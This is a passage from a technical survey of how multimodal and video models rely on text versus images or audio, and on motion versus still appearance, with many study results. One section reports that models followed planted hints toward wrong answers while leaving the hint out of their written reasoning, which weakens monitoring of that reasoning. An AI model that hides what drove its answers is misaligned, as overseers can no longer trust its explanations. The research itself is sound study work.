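|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 7.2 | 77.5 | 91 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 15.3 | 78.3 | 84 |
| InternVL3-14B | 45.8 | 37.5 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.2 | 35.4 | 40 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.0 | 33.4 | 39 |

Most of the 18 models followed the text more often than the image, but the last three in the table did the reverse. Every model could read both inputs, so poor image perception is less likely to explain these results than the mathematics scores. These results are averages, and the rates varied widely between categories. GPT-4o-mini followed the image in 94.4% of conflicts about sport and 19.4% of those about counting. Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed it in 77.6% of conflicts about objects and 18.0% of those about sentiment. Within each model family that the researchers compared, larger versions followed the image more often.

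Small changes in input quality also shifted the preference. Visual noise made models follow the text more, and spelling or grammatical errors made them follow the image more, even though the models could still read the damaged input almost as well. Instructions had a larger effect here than in the earlier study. Qwen2-VL-7B followed the image in 32.3% of conflicts when instructed to, compared with 15.3% otherwise.

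Qwen2-VL-7B's text share was 29% on photographs in the first study but 84% in the second, although both used questions about everyday scenes. In the first study, the model received a warning about errors in the text and answered in its own words. In the second, it received no warning in the main test and had only two options. Either difference could have affected the results, as could the way each group wrote its misleading texts. The first study's 29% also leaves out answers that matched neither input. The model probably gave many such answers, because the wrong text lowered its accuracy by 35 points, more than such a low text share would suggest. A claim such as "Qwen2-VL-7B prefers text" is therefore incomplete without a description of the test behind it.

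### Speech against text

In all of these tests, the text states an answer, whereas the model must work out an answer from the image. A model might follow the text because it is text, or because a stated answer is easier to use than a scene. Speech allows a cleaner comparison because a recording and a transcript can contain the same sentence.

In *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, Billa (2026) paired recordings in eight languages with transcripts in which one detail was wrong, such as "five cats" for "three cats". Each of the 57,602 pairs came with a two-choice question about the altered detail. The prompt warned that the transcript might be incorrect and told the model to answer from what it heard. The text share, meaning the fraction of answers that match the transcript, therefore measures how often a model fails to follow the instruction, rather than which input it would rely on without the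 instruction.

As a control, Billa replaced the recording with a written transcript, so the model had to choose between two texts under the same warning. Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the wrong text in 1.6% of these cases, compared with 16.6% when the correct version was a recording. For GPT-4o, the figures were 0.9% and 23.2%. Both models could evidently follow the instruction when everything was in writing. Billa concludes that the models are worse at using the content of speech in a conflict when it arrives as sound, and that the content itself isn't the problem.

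Mishearing accounts for some of the remaining errors. With only two options, a model that mishears the recording will choose the transcript's answer even if it ignores the transcript. The error rate with the recording alone roughly shows how often this happens. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Wrong with audio alone | Followed wrong text, all languages | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
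| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8 | 16.6 | 8.1 | 31.8 |
| GPT-4o | 7.3 | 23.2 | 11.3 | 42.8 |
| Ultravox | 17.8 | 48.8 | 39.2 | 57.6 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 22.1 | 63.2 | 69.2 | 56.2 |

All four models followed the wrong text far more often than their errors on audio alone would predict, but for GPT-4o those errors could account for nearly a third of these cases. The first three models followed text more in Chinese, Japanese and Arabic than in the five European languages. Qwen2-Audio did the reverse, which Billa suggests may reflect its training data.

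The wording of the warning made a large difference. In English and Japanese, Gemini followed the wrong text in 19.0% of cases with a mild warning, 7.9% when told to ignore the transcript completely, and 3.8% when told that someone had deliberately corrupted it. Asking the model to transcribe the recording before answering raised the figure to 33%. This increase is hard to explain if the models simply reason better over text, because a faithful transcription would also have put the correct detail into text. The model may have copied the supplied transcript instead of transcribing the audio, but we can't tell from the percentages alone.

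### Medical images against reports

Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2025), in *On the Risk of Misleading Reports*, created conflicts by swapping inputs between patients. They used 10,000 chest X-rays with radiology reports and 2,000 eye scans with clinical notes, and asked six open models for a yes-or-no diagnosis. They replaced either the text or the image with one from a patient with the opposite diagnosis, then measured the share of predictions that changed from right to wrong, counting the original patient's diagnosis as right.

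Swapping the text changed more than 60% of predictions from right to wrong for both Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-1.5, while swapping the image had little effect. The gap between the two kinds of swap was smaller for LLaVA-Med, which has medical training, than for the general models. After a text swap, LLaVA-Med and Llama 3.2 were more likely to be wrong when their confidence was high than when it was low.

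The researchers conclude that the models are strongly biased towards text and frequently disregard the image. The swaps do show that the text decided most of these predictions. But many of the models performed tolerably with the text alone and very badly with the image alone, so the swaps don't show that the models favoured text over an image they could read. Keeping only the items a model could answer from either input alone would have removed many of the conflicts. A wrong report leads to a wrong diagnosis whether the model disregards the X-ray or can't read it, but the remedy differs. A model that can't read X-rays needs better vision, and training it to rely less on reports would only make it guess.

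Following the report may also be reasonable. A radiologist normally writes it after examining the X-ray, so it is often an expert's summary of the same evidence. The swap tests a situation where the report doesn't describe the X-ray, such as when it has been filed under the wrong patient.

### Whether written reasoning reveals the stream

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which might reveal which input they followed. Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (April 2026), using mathematics problems that appeared entirely within an image. They added a written hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor had chosen B. They counted only problems that a model usually solved without the hint, so difficulty alone wouldn't explain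 a hinted answer.

The effect of a hint is the increase in the probability of the answer it suggests:

$$\text{effect} = P(\text{hinted answer} \mid \text{hint}) - P(\text{hinted answer} \mid \text{no hint})$$

The researchers estimated both probabilities from ten attempts per problem. If a model gives the hinted answer in seven of ten attempts with the hint and one of ten without it, the effect is 0.6. This experiment used four of the study's 18 models: two Qwen2.5-VL models trained to follow instructions and two Qwen3-VL models trained to reason at length. Nearly every kind of hint shifted all four towards the wrong answer, and the professor's opinion had more influence than the user's.

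A second model then read the written reasoning. In one task, it was told that there might have been a hint and judged whether the hint had influenced the answer. In another, it was told nothing about hints and judged whether the answer rested mainly on the image or on text. It detected the hint more easily with the reasoning-trained models, which mentioned it more often. The modality was easier to judge with the instruction-trained models, because their short explanations tended to contradict the image or their own conclusions. One of them calculated an angle of 55°, noted that this wasn't among the options, and gave the hinted answer, D, without mentioning the hint.

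The longer explanations were harder to judge. In one case, a reasoning-trained model calculated the correct length, checked it by a second method, and then gave the professor's answer instead. Its reasoning mentioned the professor, so a reader who knew about the hint could easily spot the influence. But most of the text was sound geometry about the figure, so a reader looking only for signs that the model had used the image would find plenty. Repeating the modality judgements with another open model gave lower scores, and a partial check with GPT-5.4-mini gave similar ones, so a weak judge is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

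Results from the wider set of 18 models suggest that explanations can mislead partly because a model may write them after choosing its answer and leave out whatever determined the choice. The researchers stopped the reasoning at successive points and recorded which answer the model would have given. Many models had their final answer before the first step or soon after it, and the later steps usually strengthened that answer. The instruction-trained version of Qwen3-VL-8B had at least half of its correct final answers in place before any reasoning.

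Most hints had about the same effect when the researchers drew them into the image as when they typed them in the prompt. If a model follows a professor's opinion equally well in either format, it is responding to the opinion, so the effect of the typed version is not evidence that the model prefers text.

### From conflicts to ordinary inputs

In these studies, text often had more influence than the image or recording it contradicted, especially in older and smaller open models, but several models followed the image more often than not. A single model's preference could also change with the subject of the question, the quality of the inputs or one sentence in the prompt. None of the studies tested the leading models of 2026 on contradictory inputs.

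Even a stable preference might not describe what a model does when its inputs agree. Suppose a model first checks whether a photograph matches its caption, then answers from the photograph if they match and from the caption if they don't. Its text share in a cue-conflict test would be 100%. On ordinary examples, where the two match, it would use the caption only for the check and take every answer from the photograph.

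No study here shows that a real model works this way, but there are signs that a conflict can change more than how much weight the model gives each input. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, the models scored above 95% with either input alone, but when the inputs conflicted, about 15% of the answers from LLaVA-NeXT-7B and from GPT-4o-mini depended on the order of the options or matched neither input. Interventions inside the network, for example on attention heads that route information from one modality or the other, can test more directly whether a model handles conflicts by a separate path.

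The size of the contradiction may also matter. "Three cats" and "five cats" can't both be right, so the model has to choose. If two cues differ only slightly, as when a picture and a sound place an object a few degrees apart, the model could settle on a point between them, and a test that records only which cue the model followed would miss that compromise.

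## Testing whether a video model uses motion or still appearance

Motion and appearance are hard to test separately in a video because both come from the same pixels. An investigator can replace a picture and leave the question about it unchanged, because the model receives the two as separate inputs. But motion is the difference between a video's frames, so removing the frames removes the motion too. Freezing the video removes the motion, but a frame of a runner in mid-stride still shows that somebody is running. Hiding every surface while keeping the movement still reveals some shape, because points that move together form an outline.

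A model can extract static information, such as colour, texture and scene, from a single frame, but it needs several frames together to extract dynamic information. Every test in the table removes some static or some dynamic information, but also leaves or adds something unwanted.

| Change to the video | What it removes | What it leaves or adds |
|---|---|---|
| One frame only | All motion, and the content of the other frames | Pose, objects and scene at one moment |
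| One frame repeated | The same | The same, plus false evidence that nothing moves |
| Frames shuffled | The original order | Every frame, plus movements that never happened |
| Video reversed | The direction of time | Every frame, and smooth motion |
| New visual style | Original colours and textures | Motion, and most recognisable shapes |
| Noise or dots that follow the original motion | Nearly all static information | Motion, and the outlines it reveals |
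| Background masked | The scene | The person's movement, but also pose, clothes and objects |
| Person masked | The person | The scene, and any camera movement |

### Single, repeated and shuffled frames

A model may do better with one frame than with the whole video and still benefit from the order of the frames. *EgoIntent* (2026), a benchmark that asks what a person is doing, why, and what comes next, compares several versions of the same 640 clips. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 7.41 points higher with only the last frame than with the full clip, Qwen3.5-Plus 3.08 points higher, and Molmo2-8B 2.70 points higher. Yet Molmo2-8B also scored 2.38 points higher with ordered frames than with shuffled ones.

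When a model scores lower with a single frame, that frame may have missed the important moment. *Moment-Video* (2026) tested three models on questions about brief events. Shuffling the frames lowered their scores by 2.40 to 7.90 points, while removing the frames that showed the key event lowered them by 7.67 to 15.00 points on a smaller set of questions. Much of the models' performance therefore depended on having frames that showed the event.

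Repeating one frame gives the model an input of the usual length, but nothing in the video moves. If the model has to decide whether someone is shaking a cup or holding it still, the repeated frame is evidence for holding it still.

Shuffling is the most popular test because it keeps all the frames, but it creates artificial motion. Suppose a person walks across the picture, standing at positions 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in successive frames. In the order 3, 1, 5, 2, 4, the person covers 11 units instead of 4 and changes direction three times. A model that judges speed by distance might then answer "running". A fall in accuracy shows that the model responds to frame order, but it combines the effect of losing the real motion with the effect of adding false motion. Shuffling can also leave clues to the original order. Sadhu and Cooper (2026), in *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models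 About Time?*, point out that physical states can reveal the chronology after a shuffle, as a full glass and an empty one would.

Reversing a video changes the order of its frames without the abrupt jumps that shuffling creates. *ORDO* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the open model Qwen3.5-9B on TVBench, a set of questions about time in video. The model scored 56.1% with the frames in order, 37.6% with them shuffled and 28.9% with them reversed, always marked against the answer for the original video. A model that ignored order would score about the same each time. The reversed score is probably lowest because the model sometimes detects the direction and correctly reports the reversed event, which is then marked wrong. Accuracy alone can't confirm this, so a better test checks which answer the model gives. For 457 questions from TOMATO, another benchmark, reversing the video makes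 a different listed answer correct, such as "decelerating" instead of "accelerating". Qwen3.5-9B chose the reversed answer in 19.9% of cases before extra training on motion and 54.5% after it.

Some reversed videos show implausible events, such as spilled milk returning to the glass, so a model may answer from its knowledge of how the world works. Sadhu and Cooper recommend test examples that show plausible events whether played forward or backward.

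### Motion without appearance

Restyling a video, for example as a painting, changes its colours and textures but keeps its movement. *Is Appearance Free Action Recognition Possible?* (2022) argues that earlier work of this kind left information in single frames as a confounding factor. A painted horse is still recognisable, so a model can guess "riding" from the horse alone.

The same paper introduced a more thorough method based on optical flow, an estimate of how far and in which direction each point moves between two frames. A program computes the optical flow of an ordinary video and uses it to animate an image of random noise. Each frame on its own looks like noise, and the person in the video is visible only when the noise moves.

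People can still recognise actions in such videos, so the videos evidently preserve enough motion to identify the action. Kumar and Giese (2026), in *Appearance-free Action Recognition*, showed 22 participants a few ordinary clips of five exercises, such as push-ups and lunges, and then tested them without any practice on the altered clips. Participants were right 98.9% of the time on ordinary videos and 84.0% on moving noise, where guessing would give 20%. The background often stands still in the noise videos, which makes the moving body easy to pick out, so Kumar and Giese also made a harder version from 500 sparse dots, each of which jumped to a new random place after eight frames. Participants were right 78.7% of the time on this version.

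Standard video models trained only on the ordinary clips lost much more accuracy than people did. A model with a separate motion pathway came closer to human performance. A model that uses motion in natural videos could still score poorly here, because noise is unlike anything in the training data. A good score shows that the model can use motion when no other cue is available, but not that motion decided its answers on the original videos, where appearance was available too.

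Another problem with point-light displays, which show a moving body only as dots at its joints, is that they keep some static form. *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (2025) notes that people can detect an upright figure in a single frame. One Gemini model took such a frame for a constellation, while others recognised a body. Rotating the picture by 20 degrees disrupted every model tested. *Evaluating point-light biological motion in multimodal large language models* (2025) reports consistently low performance on the moving displays.

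### Masking the person or the background

*Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (2019) cites earlier findings that video classifiers designed to capture motion still identified actions with high accuracy when researchers shuffled the frames or masked the actor.

Kobayashi, Ding and Tamaki (2025), in *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition*, tested TimeSformer, a video transformer, on 32 kinds of action that earlier researchers had selected because people recognised them much better with the frames in order. TimeSformer's accuracy was 80.9% on the full videos. It was about 62% (77.0% of the full-video accuracy) when the person was erased and the gap filled in to match the surroundings, and about 19% (23.4% of the full-video accuracy) when only the person was visible. So a model that has learned which actions happen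 in which places may not need motion for a task, even if people do.

Erasing the person leaves a normal-looking scene, but the human-only videos show a figure on a single flat colour. Kobayashi and colleagues suspect that this unfamiliar look affects the human-only scores, so the gap between 62% and 19% probably overstates the preference for backgrounds.

Another test places a person in a scene that suggests a different action and checks which of the two actions the model chooses. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky, 2025) used videos such as one of somebody eating ice cream on a basketball court. The models chose among the person's action, the action that belonged to the background, and three unrelated ones. InternVL3-8B, an open model for images, video and text, chose the person's action in 40.3% of cases and the background's in 48.8%. The 78-billion-parameter version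 chose the person's action more often (45.7%), but it chose the background's almost as often as the smaller model did (48.4%). CLIP, which received only the middle frame, chose the person's action in 29.3% of cases and the background's in 53.7%.

Giving InternVL3 more frames shifted its answers from the background towards the person. The researchers conclude that temporal information helps the model focus on human motion. But more frames also provide more views of the person's pose and of the objects in their hands, and the experiment doesn't separate these from motion. All the masking tests share this weakness, because separating the person from the background doesn't separate motion from still appearance. For example, a violin under someone's chin identifies the action in any frame. *Mitigating and Evaluating Static Bias of Action Representations* (2022) treats static cues in the foreground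 as a separate bias.

### When shuffling changes nothing

In April 2026, Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues published the clearest recent example of an unchanged score, in *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* They tested eight vision-language models and two specialist classifiers on videos of facial expressions. The MAFW test set had 495 videos of 11 emotions and the DFEW test set had 700 videos of 7, each divided equally among its emotions. The table gives F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, averaged over the emotions.

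| Model | MAFW, in order | MAFW, shuffled | DFEW, in order | DFEW, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.2449 | 0.2506 | 0.4552 | 0.4534 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.2738 | 0.2615 | 0.5511 | 0.5538 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3758 | 0.3626 | 0.6008 | 0.5778 |
| MAE-DFER (specialist) | 0.3602 | 0.3041 | 0.5645 | 0.4802 |
| HiCMAE (specialist) | 0.3993 | 0.3345 | 0.5725 | 0.4797 |

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the vision-language models treat a video as an unordered bag of frames, but this is only one possible explanation.

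The frames might carry little information about order. The vision-language models' baseline sampling rate was about one frame per second, and the researchers stress that the most telling expressions last a quarter to half a second. Most of an expression's rise and fall would then occur between frames, so shuffling them would do little harm even to a model that used order perfectly. The specialists' losses of 15–16% suggest that order matters for this task, but those classifiers had learned from ordered videos, so the artificial facial movements created by shuffling may have misled them. Order also can't explain the whole gap between the specialists and the vision-language models, since both specialists scored higher with shuffled frames than Qwen2.5-VL did with ordered ones.

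A third possibility is that the model scores too close to chance for its accuracy to fall much. This only partly explains Qwen2.5-VL's result, since it identified 27% of the MAFW videos correctly, against 9% for guessing. It better explains a result from Sadhu and Cooper, who asked models what would have happened in videos of colliding objects if something had been different, with a choice of four answers. Gemma-3-12B scored 7.6% with ordered frames, 10.5% with shuffled frames and 18.1% with none. All three scores are below the 25% expected from guessing, so the small difference between ordered and shuffled frames doesn't show how the model handles time. On the same 105 questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 66.7%, 67.6% and 16.2% respectively. It clearly used the frames, but either ignored their order or could answer without it.

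Accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change. Qwen2.5-VL got the same share of MAFW videos right in both conditions, but its average precision rose from 0.28 to 0.35, so some of its predictions must have changed. Small test sets can miss real effects, too. In 38 of Sadhu and Cooper's 41 comparisons, the confidence interval for the benefit of correct order included zero, but the median interval was 10.2 points wide. They warn that such a result doesn't show that order makes no difference.

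### Paired videos with opposite answers

To answer correctly on two videos that have the same frames but opposite answers, a model must use frame order. For example, a clip of a ball speeding up shows the ball slowing down when played backwards. If the test asks the same two-choice question about both versions, three kinds of behaviour that look alike after an ordinary frame shuffle give different results.

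| What the model does | Single videos right | Both videos of a pair right |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores order, so it gives both videos the same answer | 50% | 0% |
| Guesses at random | 50% | 25% |
| Reads the order correctly | 100% | 100% |

Luan and colleagues state the condition formally. Let $\mathcal{M}(V)$ be the frames of video $V$ without their order, $q$ the question, and $c$ and $c'$ two possible answers. Order is necessary for telling $c$ from $c'$ if

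$$P(\mathcal{M}(V) \mid q, y=c) = P(\mathcal{M}(V) \mid q, y=c')$$

The same collection of frames is then equally likely under either answer, so a model that receives the frames without their order can do no better than always giving the more common answer. The pairs must also balance other cues. If every ball that sped up moved to the right, a model could answer from direction alone.

*TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, February 2026) is a benchmark that uses a looser version of this design with real videos. It has 600 pairs of videos in which the objects and setting match but the events differ. Each pair has two questions, and the right answer to each question flips between the videos. The main score, instance accuracy, is the percentage of pairs for which the model answers both questions correctly for both videos. Random guessing would score 6.3%, and people scored 98.2%. Gemini 3 Pro,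 the best of more than 20 models, scored 48.2%, and GPT-5 scored 46.3%.

Most of the paired videos are separate recordings, so small differences between their frames could reveal the answer. The researchers checked for this by running GPT-5 on reduced inputs.

| GPT-5's input | Single answers right (%) | Same question right for both videos (%) | All four right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full video | 77.3 | 58.5 | 46.3 |
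| One random frame | 52.2 | 14.8 | 4.5 |
| Question only | 47.3 | 9.4 | 1.5 |
| Shuffled frames | 49.6 | 10.7 | 3.0 |
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 25.0 | 6.3 |

Without ordered frames, GPT-5's single answers are at chance, so neither still details nor the wording of the questions revealed much about the correct answers. The middle column is well below the 25% expected from random guessing, which means the model tended to give both videos the same answer.

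GPT-5 uses frame order, although Li and colleagues describe current models as "time-blind". In their own check, shuffling the frames lowered its accuracy from 77.3% to 49.6%, so practically all of its success depended on the sequence. But it often uses order badly, especially for properties such as speed and force, where its instance accuracy was 32.4%. Some of its errors also come from missing evidence, because the main test gave models one frame per second. At five frames per second, GPT-5's instance accuracy rose to 51.0% and Gemini 3 Pro's to 56.2%, although both fell again at ten.

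A model that fails on paired videos might not encode the motion at all, or might encode it and not use it. Luan and colleagues tested these two possibilities on 164 TOMATO clips of things speeding up or slowing down. Qwen3.5-9B chose between the two answers at chance, with 52% correct. A linear probe on an early layer could tell them apart 83% of the time, so the model encoded the change of speed without using it in its answer. The researchers then trained the model on 4,000 synthetic clips. Its accuracy on the TOMATO clips rose to 90%, and its instance accuracy on TimeBlind rose from 25.0% to 42.7%. The same training with shuffled frames slightly lowered the TimeBlind score. Removing the directions the probes had found changed the models' choices by at most 1.2 points, so the probes don't identify the signal behind the improved answers.

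These tests are still necessary when a model scores high on a benchmark about time. *IsoVRBench* (2026) examines reward models, which rate generated videos, and finds that their rankings on existing benchmarks don't predict how well they tell a video from its shuffled copy. Rankings on TempCompass, a benchmark built to test temporal understanding, instead correlated with the models' ability to judge whether a video matches its description.

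### Finding the static feature responsible

The tests so far can show that a model relies on still appearance, but not which part of it causes errors. *TROVE* (Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues, December 2025) presents an automated search for the appearance features that cause errors. The search needs a trained video classifier and labelled videos.

TROVE splits the videos into frames, repeats each frame to make a motionless video, and records the model's internal representation of it. It then groups similar frames, so that one group might contain frames with trees. For each group $C$ and each action $y$, it adds two scores. The first is the accuracy lost when the feature is present, calculated over videos of action $y$:

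$$\text{ECS} = \text{accuracy without } C - \text{accuracy with } C$$

The second uses only the frames in $C$ that come from misclassified videos of $y$. It is the average probability that the model gives to its original wrong answer $\hat y_i$ when it sees frame $I_i$ repeated:

$$\text{SBS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(\hat y_i \mid I_i, I_i, \dots, I_i)$$

Suppose a classifier recognises 80% of videos of people swinging on something when no trees are visible and 50% when trees are visible. The first score is the difference, 0.3. If the classifier also assigns an average probability of 0.7 to the same wrong answer, "climbing tree", when given single frames with trees, adding this to the first score gives a total of 1.0.

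Varma and colleagues tested TROVE on known biases by training 101 models on synthetic videos of a blue circle moving north, south, east or west. In the training data, a red background, red rectangle or red circle appeared mostly with southward movement, so the models learned to associate red with south. A motionless circle has no direction, so when a model was shown a single frame repeated as a video, any confident answer had to come from a static cue. Among the 100 frames that TROVE ranked highest for the affected direction, between 97.8% and 100% showed the planted feature, depending on its type. Ranking frames by the model's confidence alone did almost as well for rectangles (95.6%) but much worse for backgrounds (64.6%) and circle colour (57.9%).

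All 101 models had a strong planted bias, so these results don't show how often TROVE would raise a false alarm for a model without one. Real actions are also less clear-cut than moving circles. A single frame of someone on a swing is good evidence of swinging, so a confident answer from that frame may be reasonable.

Some of TROVE's findings on real models were checked with separate labels. TROVE linked the errors of VideoCLIP-XL, a video and text model, on "sticking tongue out" to the presence of babies. An object detector confirmed that accuracy on this action was 15.4 points lower when babies were visible, and the wrong answers included "baby waking up" and "carrying baby". For a model that compares chest X-rays over time, TROVE linked signs of severe pneumonia in one image to errors on patients who were improving. Accuracy was 16.7 points lower when those signs were present. Across six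 video models, the search found an average of 84.5 such error-linked features per model, compared with 134.5 for models trained only on still images.

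## What the branches of two-stream video networks encode

Most video models take in motion and appearance through the same frames, so the tests so far have had to alter the video. Some networks instead have one branch for appearance and another for motion. Both branches usually encode some of each, so comparing their outputs doesn't reliably show whether appearance or motion drove a decision.

### One frame and ten flow fields

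Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Two-Stream Convolutional Networks for Action Recognition in Videos*, combined two convolutional networks. The spatial branch receives a single frame. The temporal branch receives only optical flow. Each flow field has a horizontal and a vertical component, so ten successive fields make an input of 20 channels. The researchers subtracted the average displacement from each field to reduce the effect of camera movement. (They mention a link to the brain's two visual pathways but do not investigate it.)

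Each branch produces a probability for each possible action. The network then averages the two sets of probabilities or passes them to a linear classifier trained to combine them. The table gives accuracy, in per cent, on two sets of short videos, one covering 101 actions and the other 51.

| | UCF-101 | HMDB-51 |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial branch alone | 73.0 | 40.5 |
| Temporal branch alone | 83.7 | 54.6 |
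| Average of the two | 86.9 | 58.0 |
| Linear classifier on both | 88.0 | 59.4 |

This is late fusion, so each branch's vote is readable. With averaging, the probability of an action $y$ is

$$p(y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,p_{\text{spatial}}(y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,p_{\text{temporal}}(y)$$

and each branch contributes exactly half of its own probability, with no interaction between them.

We can use the votes to explain errors. The network did worst on hammering. The spatial branch confused it with head massage, possibly because faces are prominent in both, and the temporal branch confused it with brushing teeth, because a hand moves up and down in both. Invented probabilities can illustrate how the two branches together might still classify a hammering video correctly.

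| | Hammering | Head massage | Brushing teeth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial branch | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Temporal branch | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| Average | 0.425 | 0.30 | 0.275 |

The network predicts "hammering" although neither branch ranked it first, so neither stream drove this decision alone. An investigator can tell this only because both branches' probabilities are available.

Separate inputs also make a cue-conflict test easy. An investigator can give the spatial branch a frame from one video and the temporal branch the optical flow from another, which is impossible with a model that receives only ordinary frames.

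### What optical flow carries besides motion

The temporal branch's prediction may not be based on how things move. In *On the Integration of Optical Flow and Action Recognition*, Sevilla-Lara, Jampani and colleagues (2017) altered the inputs of Temporal Segment Networks, a later two-stream network, and tested each branch on UCF-101.

| Change at test time | Flow branch (%) | Image branch (%) |
|---|---|---|
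| None | 86.85 | 85.43 |
| Colours replaced at random | 84.30 | 34.23 |
| Flow fields shuffled | 78.64 | – |
| Frames shuffled before computing flow | 59.55 | – |

The flow branch receives flow fields in blocks of five. Shuffling the fields within each block disrupts the path of a movement but leaves each field correct, and it lowered accuracy by only about eight percentage points. When the researchers instead shuffled the video frames before computing the flow, the flow generally no longer matched the physical motion, yet accuracy was still far above chance, which is about 1%. They point out that such flow still captures the shapes of moving objects.

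Sevilla-Lara and colleagues conclude that flow is useful mainly because it stays much the same when colours and clothing change. The colour test supports this well. The shuffling test in the last row is weaker evidence that motion is unimportant, because shuffling doesn't remove all the motion. The flow from the second frame to the fifth is still a real displacement, only larger than usual, and a hand moving up and down still produces vertical flow when the frames are out of order.

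### When the branches exchange information

When the branches merge before the final probabilities, the network no longer gives a separate prediction for each stream, because the layers after the merge work from one set of features. Feichtenhofer, Pinz and Zisserman (2016), in *Convolutional Two-Stream Network Fusion for Video Action Recognition*, found that merging the branches at a convolutional layer instead of at the final probabilities used far fewer parameters without losing accuracy.

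Feichtenhofer, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *SlowFast Networks for Video Recognition*, removed the optical flow as well. Both branches, called pathways, receive ordinary colour frames from the same clip, but at different rates. In the basic version, the slow pathway takes 4 frames from a 64-frame clip, and the fast pathway takes 32. The fast pathway has one eighth as many channels, which is meant to limit how much spatial detail it can represent. Lateral connections pass the fast pathway's features to the slow pathway at four points in the network.

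At the end, the network averages each pathway's features over space and time, joins the two resulting vectors $h_S$ and $h_F$, and applies one linear layer. The logit of an action $y$ is therefore

$$z_y = w_y^S \cdot h_S + w_y^F \cdot h_F + b_y$$

The score still splits into a slow part and a fast part, but the slow part also depends on the fast pathway, because the lateral connections have already added content from that pathway to $h_S$. The split is therefore harder to interpret than the one in the 2014 design.

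The lateral connections between the two pathways account for most of the benefit of having both. On Kinetics-400, a large set of videos of 400 actions, the slow pathway trained alone was 72.6% accurate and the fast pathway 51.7%. Joining them only at the end raised accuracy to 73.5%, and adding the best type of lateral connection raised it to 75.6%.

The fast pathway receives whole frames, eight times as many as the slow one, so it isn't a pure motion branch either. Some of its benefit could come from details visible in single frames that the slow pathway misses. Using greyscale frames in the fast pathway lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points, so colour contributes little. On AVA, a dataset of actions in films, adding the fast pathway helped most with clapping and swimming, which suggests that motion is at least part of the benefit.

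### Sorting channels by what they respond to

The design and input of a branch are not enough to tell what it encodes. In *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode*, Kowal, Siam and colleagues (2022) proposed measuring it. Their units of analysis are the channels of a layer, each of which produces one map of activations.

They first make pairs of videos that share only one type of information. A dynamic pair is the same video repainted in two styles, so the movement matches but the colours and textures differ. A static pair is a repainted video and a copy with its frames shuffled, so the frames match but their order differs. They then run both videos in each pair through a trained network and average each channel over space and time, which gives one number per channel for each video.

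For each channel $i$, they correlate the numbers for the first videos with the numbers for the second videos across all pairs of type $F$ (static or dynamic):

$$s_F^i = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(z_1^F(i),\, z_2^F(i))}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(z_1^F(i))\,\operatorname{Var}(z_2^F(i))}}$$

A channel that responds to red surfaces gives similar values for a video and its shuffled copy, but not for two repainted versions of the same video, so its static correlation is high and its dynamic correlation is low. A channel that responds to leftward movement shows the reverse.

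A channel is static if only its static correlation is above 0.5, dynamic if only its dynamic correlation is, joint if both are, and residual if neither is. Kowal and colleagues chose this threshold because it is halfway between no correlation and a perfect positive one, and their main comparisons between networks also held at higher thresholds.

A second measure describes a whole layer. If $S_F$ is the average of $s_F^i$ over the layer's channels, the share of the layer assigned to $F$ is

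$$\frac{e^{S_F}}{e^{S_{\text{static}}} + e^{S_{\text{dynamic}}} + e^{S_{\text{identical}}}}$$

where $S_{\text{identical}}$ is the correlation for two copies of the same video, which is always 1. (The published formula adds up the channels, but a value of 1 for identical videos requires an average.)

Suppose a layer has four channels.

| Channel | Static correlation | Dynamic correlation | Type |
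|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | Static |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | Dynamic |
| C | 0.8 | 0.7 | Joint |
| D | 0.4 | 0.1 | Residual |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.45 | |

The threshold puts one channel, or 25%, in each group. For the layer-wise measure, the three exponentials are $e^{0.60} = 1.82$, $e^{0.45} = 1.57$ and $e^{1} = 2.72$, which total 6.11. The layer is therefore 29.8% static and 25.7% dynamic, and the remaining 44.5% comes from the identical pairs.

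The layer-wise percentages make sense only in comparison with one another. If every correlation were zero, the formula would still rate the layer 21% static and 21% dynamic, because $e^0$ is 1. Perfect correlations for both would give only 33% each. A score of "21% dynamic" therefore doesn't mean that a fifth of the layer's channels detect motion.

### What the 2022 measurements found

Kowal and colleagues measured networks trained on Kinetics-400, including several convolutional networks and two early video transformers, MViT and TimeSformer. Almost all the single-stream networks were biased towards static information in their last layer and had mainly static and joint channels. The exception was the fast pathway trained on its own, which had a significant number of dynamic channels. It had more when trained together with a slow pathway.

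The slow pathway also changed when it was paired with a fast pathway. The dynamic share of its last layer rose from 21.6% to 24.2% in the version with four slow frames, and by 3.3 points in the version with eight. The lateral connections are the obvious route for this dynamic information, although the change is small.

Some of the "dynamic" score comes from shape. A channel that responds to outlines, which largely survive repainting, can have a high dynamic correlation without detecting any movement. A network that processed each frame separately and averaged the results would have a static correlation of exactly 1, since frame order couldn't affect it, and its dynamic correlation could still be well above zero. Several networks with three-dimensional filters, which span time as well as space, had about the same dynamic share as C2D, whose filters cover only single frames. The researchers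 take this as a sign that the three-dimensional networks capture little complex motion. The similarity also suggests that part of the dynamic score of all these networks is due to shape, a confounder the researchers acknowledge in the extended version of their study.

### Datasets that were supposed to require motion

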